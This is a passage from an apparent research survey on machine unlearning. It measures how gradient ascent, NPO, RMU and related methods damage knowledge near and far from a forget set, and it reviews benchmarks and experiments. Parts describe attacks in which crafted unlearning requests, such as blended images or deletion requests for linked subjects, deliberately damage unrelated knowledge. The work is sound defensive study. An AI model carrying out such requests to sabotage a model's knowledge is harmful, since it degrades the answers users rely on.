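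The calculation also shows that the first-order rule can miss harm. In regression, the rule predicts that the loss at $x_q$ changes by $\eta\, r_f r_q \langle x_f, x_q\rangle$. The errors $r_f$ and $r_q$ are mostly noise, so their product is negative about as often as it is positive, and the predicted harm averages out to almost nothing. The real harm comes from the square of the movement, which the rule leaves out and which builds up over many steps. A provider who measured average gradient overlap once, before unlearning, could therefore see little danger to data that a long run would damage.

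### Random labels and large forget sets

Unlearning can also use ordinary training on deliberately wrong targets. In binary logistic regression, Dolgova and Stich give every forget example a new random label at each step. They assume at least as many dimensions as examples, and reference models that fit the retained targets exactly. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), the unlearned model's logit for a retained input $x_q$ then differs from the retrained model's by

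$$\alpha_q^\top\big(z_T - z_0\big).$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the logits of the forget examples before and after unlearning. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the part of $x_q$ that a combination of forget inputs can reproduce. The retained example's logits change with a weighted sum of the changes in the forget examples' logits.

When a forget set is large, an input can be far from every forget example and still be close to a combination of them. For example, if 100 forget inputs of length one are all at right angles to each other, a retained input of length one can have a similarity of just under 0.1 to each. No single pair is close, but a combination of the forget inputs reproduces almost all of the retained one. If unlearning shifts all 100 forget logits by the same amount, the retained logit shifts by nearly ten times that amount. A filter that compares retained items with forget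 items one pair at a time would miss this.

If random labeling runs to convergence with weight decay, the model drifts toward giving every input a probability of one half instead of approaching the retrained model.

Training on the full retain set during unlearning helps only partly. As weight decay approaches zero, the unlearned model matches a retrained model on every retained training example, but on new inputs an error remains from whatever part of the input lies along the forget directions. A provider that tested the unlearned model only on the retain set would therefore find nothing wrong, even though users asking new, related questions would still get altered answers.

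### Experiments on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich first removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits. With both GA and random labels, the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy compared with a model retrained without 9.

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted half the training images of one class. Retraining is a demanding comparison because a retrained model still recognizes that class from the other half. The table shows how many percentage points GA's accuracy fell below that of retraining.

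| Class with half its images deleted | All retained images | Retained images of that class | Test images of that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | −1.3 | −33.1 | −18.6 |
| Oak tree | −4.4 | −34.5 | −22.3 |
| Apple | −4.3 | −28.7 | −30.0 |
| Hamster | −1.9 | −30.7 | −31.3 |
| Road | −2.8 | −27.8 | −25.2 |
| Shark | −3.3 | −43.2 | −23.3 |

GA barely distinguished the couches it was supposed to forget from those it was supposed to keep, with 68.6% accuracy on the deleted couches and 66.6% on the retained ones. A retrained model scored 47.4% and 99.7%, so GA forgot too little about the deleted couches and lost too much accuracy on the retained ones. When the request covered 90% of the couches, accuracy on the remaining ones was 66 points lower than with retraining, while accuracy on all retained data was only 5 points lower.

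Accuracy fell most on images near the forget set, but most of the affected images were not couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a drop of 33.1 points on the 250 retained couches is about 83 images, while a drop of 1.3 points over all retained images is about 650. Some of the other affected images probably belong to classes that look like couches, since the drop also rose with similarity across all retained images. A test limited to couches would still have missed most of the affected images.

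How much the update damages nearby retained data depends on how wrong the new targets are, as well as on how close the data is to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on retained images near the forget set. These predictions roughly imitate those of a retrained model. With the new targets, the loss on retained couches shrank from 11.4 points to 2.2, although these images were as close to the deleted ones as before.

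Results with a small vision transformer trained to recognize house-number digits, again with part of the 9s deleted, fit the account less well. With half of the 9s in the forget set, GA had no effect, and accuracy on the deleted images stayed at 100%. With 90% in the forget set, GA cut overall retained accuracy by 46 points on average, with large differences between runs. Accuracy on the remaining 9s fell further, by 64 points, but the whole classifier was failing by then. The regression formula suggests that GA behaved this way because the model fitted its training images almost perfectly. GA therefore started from an error close to zero and multiplied it at each step, which would have little visible effect for a while and then a sudden large one.

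### Why unrelated subjects can overlap

Two subjects can overlap in a language model even though no reader would connect them, and one likely cause is superposition.

Interpretability researchers often treat a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of a model's internal states. A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

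*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighboring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so an active feature also registers as a weak activation of its neighbors. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features are rarely active together.

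*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that features in toy models overlap mainly when they rarely occur together. A novelist and a rule of tax law almost never appear in the same sentence, so giving them overlapping directions does the model little harm. But rare co-occurrence doesn't prevent interference during unlearning, because unlearning changes the weights. If a GA step changes how a layer responds to direction $u$, the layer's response to another direction $v$ changes in proportion to $\langle u, v\rangle$, even if no text mentions both subjects.

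The typical overlap is small. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared the vectors that represent different tokens in the output layers of four families of open models. The average squared overlap was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the model. At a width of 4,096, the typical similarity is therefore about 0.016, and the squared change in the regression model would be about 3,300 times smaller than at a similarity of 0.9.

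However, overlap with unrelated vectors grows with the size of the forget set. A forget set that covers 400 independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can reproduce, on average, about 10% of the squared length of a random unrelated vector. This estimate assumes that the directions are random, and token vectors may not behave like stored facts.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied model editing, which overwrites a single fact, and calculated what fraction of an edit to one subject would carry over to another. A value of 0 means the second subject is unaffected, and 1 means it changes as much as the first. Across pairs drawn from 128 facts in 11 models, most values were close to 0, with a long tail of much larger ones. Within a model family, the values were lower in larger models.

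The tail contained some odd pairs. In the first layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the value was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky paired with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and for Windows 8.1 paired with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues give the example that an edit changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. They consider such pairs closely related in the model's knowledge. But the names in each pair also end in the same characters, so the first layer may just be responding to shared word fragments.

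GA probably causes more interference than these figures suggest, because it works on the raw internal states. Hu and colleagues found the near-right angles only after the editing formula had corrected those states for directions that many facts share.

A small forget request would then do little damage to most unrelated subjects, but it could strongly affect a few. Anyone who could find which subjects are linked in this way could damage one by requesting the deletion of others, as Li, Zhu and colleagues propose.

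### How far this applies to language models

Linear and logistic models probably describe the geometry of unlearning in a transformer better than the size of the damage. In a transformer, the gradient over all the parameters takes the place of the input vector. A single small step follows the inner-product rule, but the gradients change during training, while a linear model's inputs stay fixed. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that distances between retained items and the forget set barely changed during their runs, and that closer items lost more ROUGE-L. But they checked the distances with a reinforcement-learning method, and a long GA run could change them much more.

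The 117-fold growth does not carry over to language models. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the output grows without limit as the error grows, but a language model's gradient with respect to a token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. With AdamW, the relevant inner product uses a rescaled forget gradient, which could change how other data rank by loss of performance.

It is also hard to define which knowledge is close to the forgotten text, because texts on the same topic are not necessarily close inside a language model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors and then trained it further on harmless text. Training on questions that asked for other authors' full names brought back the forgotten names, while training on questions about other facts about the forgotten authors did much less.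 When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, but the name questions restored the names within a few updates. The name questions were also closer to the forgotten text in the model's gradients and internal states.

This experiment measured recovery rather than damage, but the inner product of two texts' gradients is the same in either order. If training on one text lowers the loss on another, gradient ascent on the second should raise the loss on the first, at least for a small step from the same parameters. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that earlier work found this kind of damage. For example, unlearning "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about an Italian humanist, can affect "When was Donald Trump born?".

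Sentence form does not explain all of the recovery either. In another test by Yoon and colleagues, meaningless filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter answers about as well as text about Harry Potter did. Some recovery may therefore come from further training on any text.

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that closeness in topic does not predict which other knowledge a model loses. When they unlearned some facts about a fictitious author, other facts about the same author faded no faster than facts about different authors. The gradient overlap was also no larger for facts about the same author, so this result is consistent with the inner-product rule.

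For one small step, the rule follows from calculus, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test the broader claim that overlap measured before unlearning predicts which data will be damaged over a whole run. That claim would be false if, after subtracting the model's general decline, items with high overlap were damaged no more than items with low overlap. It would also lose most of its practical value if a simpler property, such as sentence form or the model's initial confidence in an answer, predicted the damage equally well.

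## Measured loss of related people and facts in ordinary unlearning

Unlearning damages related knowledge even when the request is honest. Researchers have measured this damage for real people, encyclopedia passages and hazardous subjects. An attack has to do more damage than they found.

### Loss that retraining would also cause

Some loss outside the forget set is justified. Suppose a provider removes everything about Stephen King. A model retrained without any text about King could no longer answer who wrote the novel that Stanley Kubrick adapted into *The Shining*, even though the question is partly about Kubrick. But if the unlearned model also can no longer give Kubrick's birth date, that loss is collateral, because the date appears in many documents that never mention King.

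Only a comparison with a retrained model can separate the two kinds of loss exactly. TOFU allows this comparison, and Dolgova and Stich retrained their image classifiers. The comparison is not feasible for real people. Choi and colleagues write that they could not compare their models with a perfectly unlearned one, and that doing so would be even harder in practice.

The measurements below all compare the unlearned model with the original, so they mix collateral forgetting with justified loss, which retraining without the forget set would also cause. This matters little when the forget set is fifty encyclopedia passages, since retraining without them would hardly change a large model, but it matters more when the request covers a whole person or a field such as virology.

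### Loss at three distances from the forget set

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They ran unlearning separately on each of the 100 forget sets, using the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The methods were gradient ascent (GA), negative preference optimization (NPO) and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the logits of the forget tokens lowered.

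For each model, they compared perplexity before and after unlearning on three layers of text: the forget set, other passages from the same domain, and passages from the other nine domains. A perplexity ratio of 5 means the unlearned model gives the actual next token a fifth of its former probability, on geometric average. They also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and used them to test the Llama models unlearned with GA.

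| Layer (GA on Llama-3.1-8B) | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

With every model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set and lowest on the other domains, but its size depended heavily on the method. On the forget set, it reached 12.85 for GA with Qwen, while it stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL on both models. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage outside the forget set, but the models also forgot much less of the target material.

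In the question test, accuracy outside the forget set fell by about 3.6 points in the same domain and by nearly 3 points in the others, so distance made little difference. Because nine of the ten domains were distant, most of the lost answers were unrelated to the forgotten subject. GA ran without a retain loss here, and part of the drop in the distant domains is probably a general decline in the model. Nearly all of that drop is collateral, because 50 passages support very little of what a model knows about nine other domains.

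Damage also varied widely around these averages. Some forget domains caused wider damage than others, and some domains were easier to damage. Under GA, many passages became harder to predict by far more than the average. Su and colleagues report that damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across forget sets, but this figure may be a mistake. They give the same figure for the gap between the forget set and the distant domains, where it matches 5.20 divided by 2.42.

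### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before running any unlearning. They predicted the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log R_e}{\log R_f},$$

where $R_f$ is the perplexity ratio on the forget set and $R_e$ the perplexity ratio on some other set of passages. A value of 0 means that the other passages escaped damage, and 1 means that they suffered as much as the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for the others.

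The predictors used 80 features of the two sets of text, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the sets' average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They used no gradients. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of statistical model on forget sets from nine domains and tested them on the tenth. The best explained 58% to 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method.

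A provider would not know in advance which kind of predictor to use, but it could choose the one that did best in cross-validation on the first nine domains. That predictor would have explained between 50% and 87% of the variation in the tenth. The reported rank correlations, which measure how well a predictor orders cases from least to most damage, are harder to interpret because the paper gives 0.93 for GA and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in one place, but 0.54 and 0.59 in a table for Llama that describes the same test. If the lower figures are correct, the ranking is only a rough guide.

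The distance between average embeddings was the strongest single feature. In the Llama table, these distances alone did as well as all 80 features for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for GA and NPO. This may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that facts about the same author faded no faster than facts about different authors, because the two experiments work at different scales. Broad similarity between sets of 50 passages may predict average damage even if it is little help in predicting which fact a model loses next.

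To train such a predictor, a provider would first need to complete many unlearning runs with its own model and method. Su and colleagues also tested only ordinary Wikipedia passages. A forget set written to cause damage could have features absent from the predictor's training data.

### Questions about a person's neighbors

Tests about real people show larger losses than the question test on Wikipedia passages. Xu and colleagues compared 15 versions of unlearning on Llama-3-8B in their October 2026 study of unlearning by reinforcement learning, using RWKU's questions about famous people and subjects closely related to them. The table shows some of these versions. Its first two columns give ROUGE-L recall multiplied by 100.

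| | Target | Neighbors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| GA | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| GA with retain loss | 68.8 | 81.4 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 33.9 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Training on refusals | 58.7 | 77.9 | 63.6 |
| RULE (PPO) | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| RULE (GRPO) | 32.5 | 71.9 | 63.3 |

RULE is an earlier method that rewards or penalizes whole answers, and PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms. Across all 15 versions, neighbor scores fell by 6 to 26 points while MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6, so a provider that checked only MMLU would have missed the harm.

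GA has one of the smallest neighbor losses in the table, at 7.8 points, but it lowered the target score by only 8.5 points, so it barely distinguished the target from its neighbors. NPO reduced the target score by 45.4 points and the neighbor score by 15.5. Any measurement of an attack therefore needs an honest request as its control, run with the same method to the same degree of forgetting. Otherwise the attack may look powerful only because the model forgot more.

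Some of the neighbor loss may be justified if the benchmark includes questions like the one about *The Shining*, but we can't determine how much without a retrained model.

Adding a retain loss to NPO recovered only 1.3 of the 15.5 lost points. The choice of retain text may explain why. Since retained items closer to the forget set had lost more ROUGE-L, Xu and colleagues trained more often on those items. They ranked the retain set by distance from the forget set in the model's internal states, and drew each item with a probability proportional to

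$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\lceil \alpha N\rceil}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ is the share of items that get extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much they get. With 1,000 items, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\beta = 3$, the closest item gets a weight of almost 4, the fiftieth gets 2.5, and everything beyond the hundredth gets 1. The closest 100 items then supply about 22% of the draws instead of 10%.

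With PPO, this sampling raised the neighbor score from 61.6 to 67.7, and with GRPO from 65.3 to 71.1. It barely changed how much the model forgot about the target. The original model scored 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss in each case. With GRPO, the score remained slightly below the 71.9 of RULE alone, because the sampling did not fully offset the damage from the method's other two additions, a penalty on the words that state the target fact and a term that flattens the model's predictions at those words.

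The sampling can only protect neighbors that the retain set contains. Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters with a dataset of 20 famous people and 144 neighbors, all people with popular Wikipedia pages. They trained one group of models with only general instructions as retain data, and another with questions about the neighbors added. Both groups did about equally well at forgetting the target and on general benchmarks. But the group without neighbor questions did much worse on the study's measure of retained knowledge, which covers the neighbors and general instructions.

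That measure can also overstate how well a method protects neighbors. On Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, it rose from 34.9 before unlearning to 49.2 after NPO with a retain loss. Forgetting a celebrity can't have taught the model about other people, so the rise probably came from the retain training, which used other questions about the same neighbors in the same format. The result is weak evidence about neighbors that the provider left out of that training.

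### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how unlearning affects topics that fall between the target and the general knowledge tested by a broad exam. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biosecurity questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each, and used a language model to write five multiple-choice questions per article. For the influenza B virus, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses, those ranked between 250 and 500 cover general medical subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond 500 include one about a database program.

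They tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each unlearned with a different method. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target, but they differed farther away. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Gradient difference (GD) caused a steep loss at every distance. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had found little damage. The accuracy curves were almost the same across four model families for ELM and across the two tested for representation misdirection (RMU), so the method seems to matter more than the model.

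Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell much further than accuracy on questions about the closest articles. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses particular wordings and leaves the concept mostly intact. The difference may also arise because WMDP questions test specialist knowledge, while questions based on Wikipedia test general facts that the forget set may not have covered.

The losses at large distances are probably overstated, because the methods removed all the biosecurity topics together and an article far from one topic can be close to another. Each question appears at almost eight different distances on average, so some of the losses counted as distant came from questions close to a different removed topic.

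Rinberg and colleagues consider some spread of forgetting unavoidable, because a model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces, and removing that knowledge thoroughly would mean removing some of those pieces too. A provider might accept that loss for safety reasons, but it would still be collateral forgetting, since a model retrained without the dangerous documents would keep the harmless pieces.

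Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They first wrote questions around keywords from the forget set, such as one about the agricultural uses of a chemical that also appears in bomb instructions. They discarded any question that the forget set could help answer. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

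RMU's forget set was biosecurity text. The other three methods used 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

| Method | Average grade, before → after | Answers graded 1, after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| GA with retain loss and random answers | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GA with a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
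| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

None of the original models' answers received a 1. However, the questions share words with the forget set, so some failures may be reactions to those words rather than lost knowledge. Results varied a lot between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated GA with random answers three times, updating all the model's parameters, and the average grade fell to 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 2.

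For a second set of questions, Ko and colleagues trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept only the worst failures. After RMU, 98.7% of these questions received a score of 1. Because of this selection, the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet such a failure, but the search showed that failures reach everyday subjects. One question was how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The original model's answer scored at least 7 out of 10, but after GA with the penalty for changed predictions, the model wrote "Here's" and then repeated "here" over and over. This loss is clearly collateral, because retraining without 50 samples about drugs and weapons would not cause it.

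Much of the damage came at the end of the run. After 600 steps of GA with random answers, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget prompts, and its average grade on the keyword questions was 7.0. By step 740 the harmful answers had gone, and the grade had dropped to 3.4. A provider that insists on complete forgetting may therefore do most of the damage while removing the last few harmful answers.

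Ko and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding failed questions to the retain set and running unlearning again, but the gain did not last. The average grade on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to 6.1, then fell to 2.4 and recovered to 4.7 in later rounds. Each round also produced new failures elsewhere. Training the unlearned model directly on the failed questions brought the grade back above 7, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts with one training objective and 90% with another.

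Unlearning may also damage answers on harmless topics when they follow the same patterns as answers in the forget set. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, which applies patterns from the forget set's answers, such as step-by-step instructions, to harmless topics.

A broader search found much less damage in a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared this version of Llama-2-7B with the original. One language model proposed differences between the two models' answers, and the researchers checked whether another could use each proposed difference to tell the two models' new answers apart. None of 135 proposals about values and personality passed. When the prompts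 were unfinished sentences, often about named people, about 10 of 50 passed. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or invented vague details.

These differences were slight. Using even the clearest one, the judge correctly ranked a random pair of answers, one from each model, only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the method detects patterns in typical answers, so it could easily miss severe damage to answers about a single person or fact.

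## Tests with forget sets that do not match the model's knowledge

Most unlearning experiments use a forget set that the model has certainly learned. The sender of a real request cannot see what the model has memorized, so even an honest request may leave out memorized facts or include facts that the model never learned.

If the submitted text was never in the training data, retraining without it would produce the same model, apart from random variation between training runs. Unlearning should therefore leave the model unchanged, and any loss it causes is collateral forgetting.

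### Whether the model ever learned the text

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) names authentication and target validation as the checks for deciding which changes a provider should permit. Authentication can rely on ordinary identity documents. Validation is harder, because the provider has to find out whether the text was in the training data and whether the model learned anything from it. A model may have been trained on a page once and retained nothing, or it may have learned the same fact from other pages.

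Tests for training membership typically look for text that the model predicts unusually well. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can also predict unseen text well because it resembles other text. The standard wording of a copyright page would look like training data whether or not the book was in the corpus. Near-duplicates make membership even less clear, since a new text may overlap heavily with training data, and a paraphrase may carry the same private information without matching any training document.

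Ke and colleagues subtract a multiple of the model's uncertainty about the next token from its prediction loss, so that a good prediction counts for more when the model had many plausible options. This improved average detection performance by at most 3.5%. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that membership tests do little better than chance on language models' pretraining data.

They instead use a behavioral definition: a model has memorized a fact if it consistently outputs that fact when asked. A provider can check this without the training data. The definition also covers false statements that the model consistently outputs, which a person may want removed just as much.

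### Requests that omit known facts or add unknown ones

Kim and colleagues deliberately created both kinds of mismatch. They chose 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors as targets and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten questions about each target and all the questions about the other 180 authors. An incomplete request listed five of the ten known facts per target. An overbroad request listed the same five plus five facts the model had never seen. Both runs used 60 steps of gradient ascent (GA) with no retain loss. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers.

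| | Before | Incomplete request | Overbroad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested facts that the model knew | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the omitted facts hardly more than it forgot facts about unrelated authors, so someone who leaves a fact off their list can't count on the model forgetting it. A provider might respond by adding everything the person could plausibly want removed, but that makes the request too broad.

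The overbroad request removed the known facts about as thoroughly as the incomplete one, but did much more damage elsewhere. Retraining would give the same model in both cases, because the added facts were never in the training data, so the extra loss of 25 percentage points on the other authors is all collateral damage. More thorough forgetting does not explain it either. After 24 steps, the requested facts were at 0.65 with the incomplete request and 0.62 with the overbroad one, while facts about the other authors were at 0.89 and 0.74.

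The damage looks smaller in the model's written answers. ROUGE-L recall on the other authors fell from 0.991 to 0.640 after the incomplete request and to 0.609 after the overbroad one. The unknown facts mainly made the model less confident in the correct wording. The overbroad forget set was also twice as large, which may explain part of the difference. No run added 100 known facts instead to test this.

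### Why unknown facts do more damage

GA's push on a token is one minus the token's probability, so a well-learned answer with a probability of 0.995 starts with a push of only 0.005. Suppose the request also contains "Carmen Montenegro went to school in Seville", and the model gives "Seville" a probability of 0.01. The push on that token is 0.99, about 200 times as strong, although the model never learned this fact and has nothing to forget.

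Kim and colleagues traced the damage with the inner-product rule. The overbroad forget set is half known and half unknown, so its gradient is the average of the two halves, and one small step changes the loss on the retained facts by about

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\langle g_{\text{known}},\, g_R\rangle + \langle g_{\text{unknown}},\, g_R\rangle\Big).$$

They computed both terms throughout the run and found that the unknown facts accounted for most of the damage. Their explanation is that the gradient on a known fact mostly affects that fact, while the gradient on an unknown fact has no specific target and overlaps broadly with everything else. When the fact is unknown, the update can only make "Seville" less likely by changing what the model uses to answer such questions about anyone, including the sentence pattern and the model's tendency to name a plausible city.

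The early steps fit this account. After 12 steps, the probability of the requested known facts had fallen to 0.92 under the incomplete request but only to 0.98 under the overbroad one. The unknown facts seem to have dominated the updates before the model had started to forget the known ones.

### Building the forget set from the model's own answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues prefer that providers accept only a name, which keeps the sender's text out of the forget set. But the provider then has to write the forget set itself and can mistakenly include facts the model does not know.

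*Confess What You Know* proposes a remedy called CONFS, which uses the target model's own knowledge. CONFS prompts the model five times to recall everything about the named person. GPT-4o splits the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. CONFS also prompts the model for related details, such as the publication year of a book it has mentioned. GPT-4o then turns the facts into questions. CONFS samples five new answers to each question and drops the question if they contradict the original answer too often. The process takes about four minutes per person on one GPU.

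For the 20 target authors, the consistency check cut the forget set from 757 questions to 300, while the share of the real training facts that the set recovered stayed at about 38%. That share is probably an underestimate, because one training answer can contain several facts that CONFS spreads over separate questions.

Kim and colleagues compared this forget set with two others that a provider could build without the training data. One came from asking a pretrained model to write questions and answers about the author, and the other from the method used in RWKU. They also ran unlearning on the original training questions. Gradient overlap is the cosine similarity between the gradients on the unknown facts and on the retained facts. The last two columns give probabilities after a full GA run. Both probabilities were about 0.99 before the run.

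| Forget set | Questions | Unknown facts | Gradient overlap | Target facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training questions | 400 | none | – | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Free recall | 392 | 91% | 0.84 | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU's method | 4,000 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 300 | 54% | 0.28 | 0.372 | 0.621 |

CONFS gave the best balance of the four, but over half of its facts were not in the training data. The original training questions did the most damage, although the model knew all of them, so matching the forget set to the model's knowledge does not make GA safe. Part of CONFS's advantage may come from a shorter run, since its forget set is a quarter smaller than the original.

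Gradient overlap alone also does not easily explain the results for the free-recall set. This set had by far the highest overlap, and in a separate measurement it raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53, compared with 0.31 for RWKU's method and 0.11 for CONFS. Yet after the full run, the model kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than it did with RWKU's method, perhaps because it also forgot less about the targets.

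With gradient difference (GD), the original training questions worked better than CONFS. They lowered the score on the target facts to 0.448 and left the score on the retained facts at 0.843, compared with 0.521 and 0.781 for CONFS.

On ten real celebrities from RWKU, CONFS made almost no difference under GA. Scores on questions about the targets' neighbors were 0.354 with CONFS and 0.347 with RWKU's own forget set, and MMLU scores were 0.433 and 0.432. A model knows a great deal about someone like Donald Trump, so there may be little mismatch to correct. The method should matter more for obscure people. If a model knows nothing consistent about the person, the check should remove nearly every question, rightly leaving the provider with little or nothing to unlearn.

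### Masked, rewritten and watermarked text

Other evidence suggests that the quality of the forget set hardly matters. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) damaged the forget text before unlearning by hiding 30% of the tokens at random, having the target model paraphrase the text, or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies generated text. KGW and SynthID are two watermarking methods.

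They used representation misdirection (RMU) to remove WMDP's biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, and negative preference optimization (NPO) to remove the Harry Potter books from another 7-billion-parameter model. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Forget text | WMDP (RMU) | MMLU (RMU) | Harry Potter (NPO) | Other knowledge (NPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
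| Original text | 32.3 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 57.2 |
| 30% hidden | 33.8 | 56.3 | 0.3 | 55.3 |
| Paraphrased | 31.4 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| Watermarked (KGW) | 31.3 | 56.9 | 1.0 | 56.9 |
| Watermarked (SynthID) | 32.2 | 56.8 | 1.1 | 56.4 |

With RMU, the results barely changed, and the WMDP questions that the models failed overlapped by more than 93% between each damaged version and the original. With NPO, paraphrasing reduced other knowledge by an extra 6.5 points. It also left more evidence that the books had been in the training data. Unlearning with the original text moved a membership score, for which zero is ideal, from −57.5 to −42.1, but the paraphrase moved it only to −53.4.

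Wang and colleagues attribute the stable results to the words that carry the hazardous content. They had a language model mark these words and found that about 94% survived paraphrasing and 92% survived the KGW watermark. Running RMU on the marked words alone worked about as well as running it on the full text.

Heavier damage to the text did make forgetting less effective. This happened once more than 30% of the tokens were hidden, and also with the strongest KGW watermark, which made the text repetitive and ungrammatical and left WMDP accuracy at 37.6% instead of 32.3%.

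These results are compatible with the TOFU experiment because the damaged text was still about things the model knew. "Most of Montenegro's novels are historical" is a poor copy of the training sentence but refers to the same fact, whereas a fluent sentence about an invented school refers to nothing the model has stored. The paraphrases were an especially favorable case because the target model wrote them and would have predicted them easily.

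The unlearning methods also differed, because Wang and colleagues used a retain loss and the main TOFU experiment did not. It is less clear that NPO or RMU would protect a model from unknown facts. NPO's weight starts at 1 even for an improbable answer, so "Seville" would still get a first push of 0.99. With $\beta = 1$, the weight would drop to half only when the answer's probability had fallen to a third of its initial value. RMU's forget loss also applies whether or not the model learned the text. Neither study tested RMU on text about unknown subjects, so the stable results for damaged text do not show that it is safe to unlearn any text a stranger submits.

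### Deliberate mismatch in image classifiers

Researchers had already shown that an attacker could deliberately create such a mismatch for image classifiers. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered a cloud service that no longer has the training images and runs unlearning on whatever a verified user uploads. They called the extra damage from mismatched uploads over-unlearning.

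In their simplest attack, the user asks the service to forget photographs of airplanes, each blended with a faint image of a cat, so that unlearning also damages the model's knowledge of cats. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 2,000 blended images lowered accuracy on cats by 8.1 percentage points more than an honest request did. With 400 images, the difference was 1.4 points. The attack had no measurable effect on two harder image sets, and blending in fainter images of birds, horses or ships lowered accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points.

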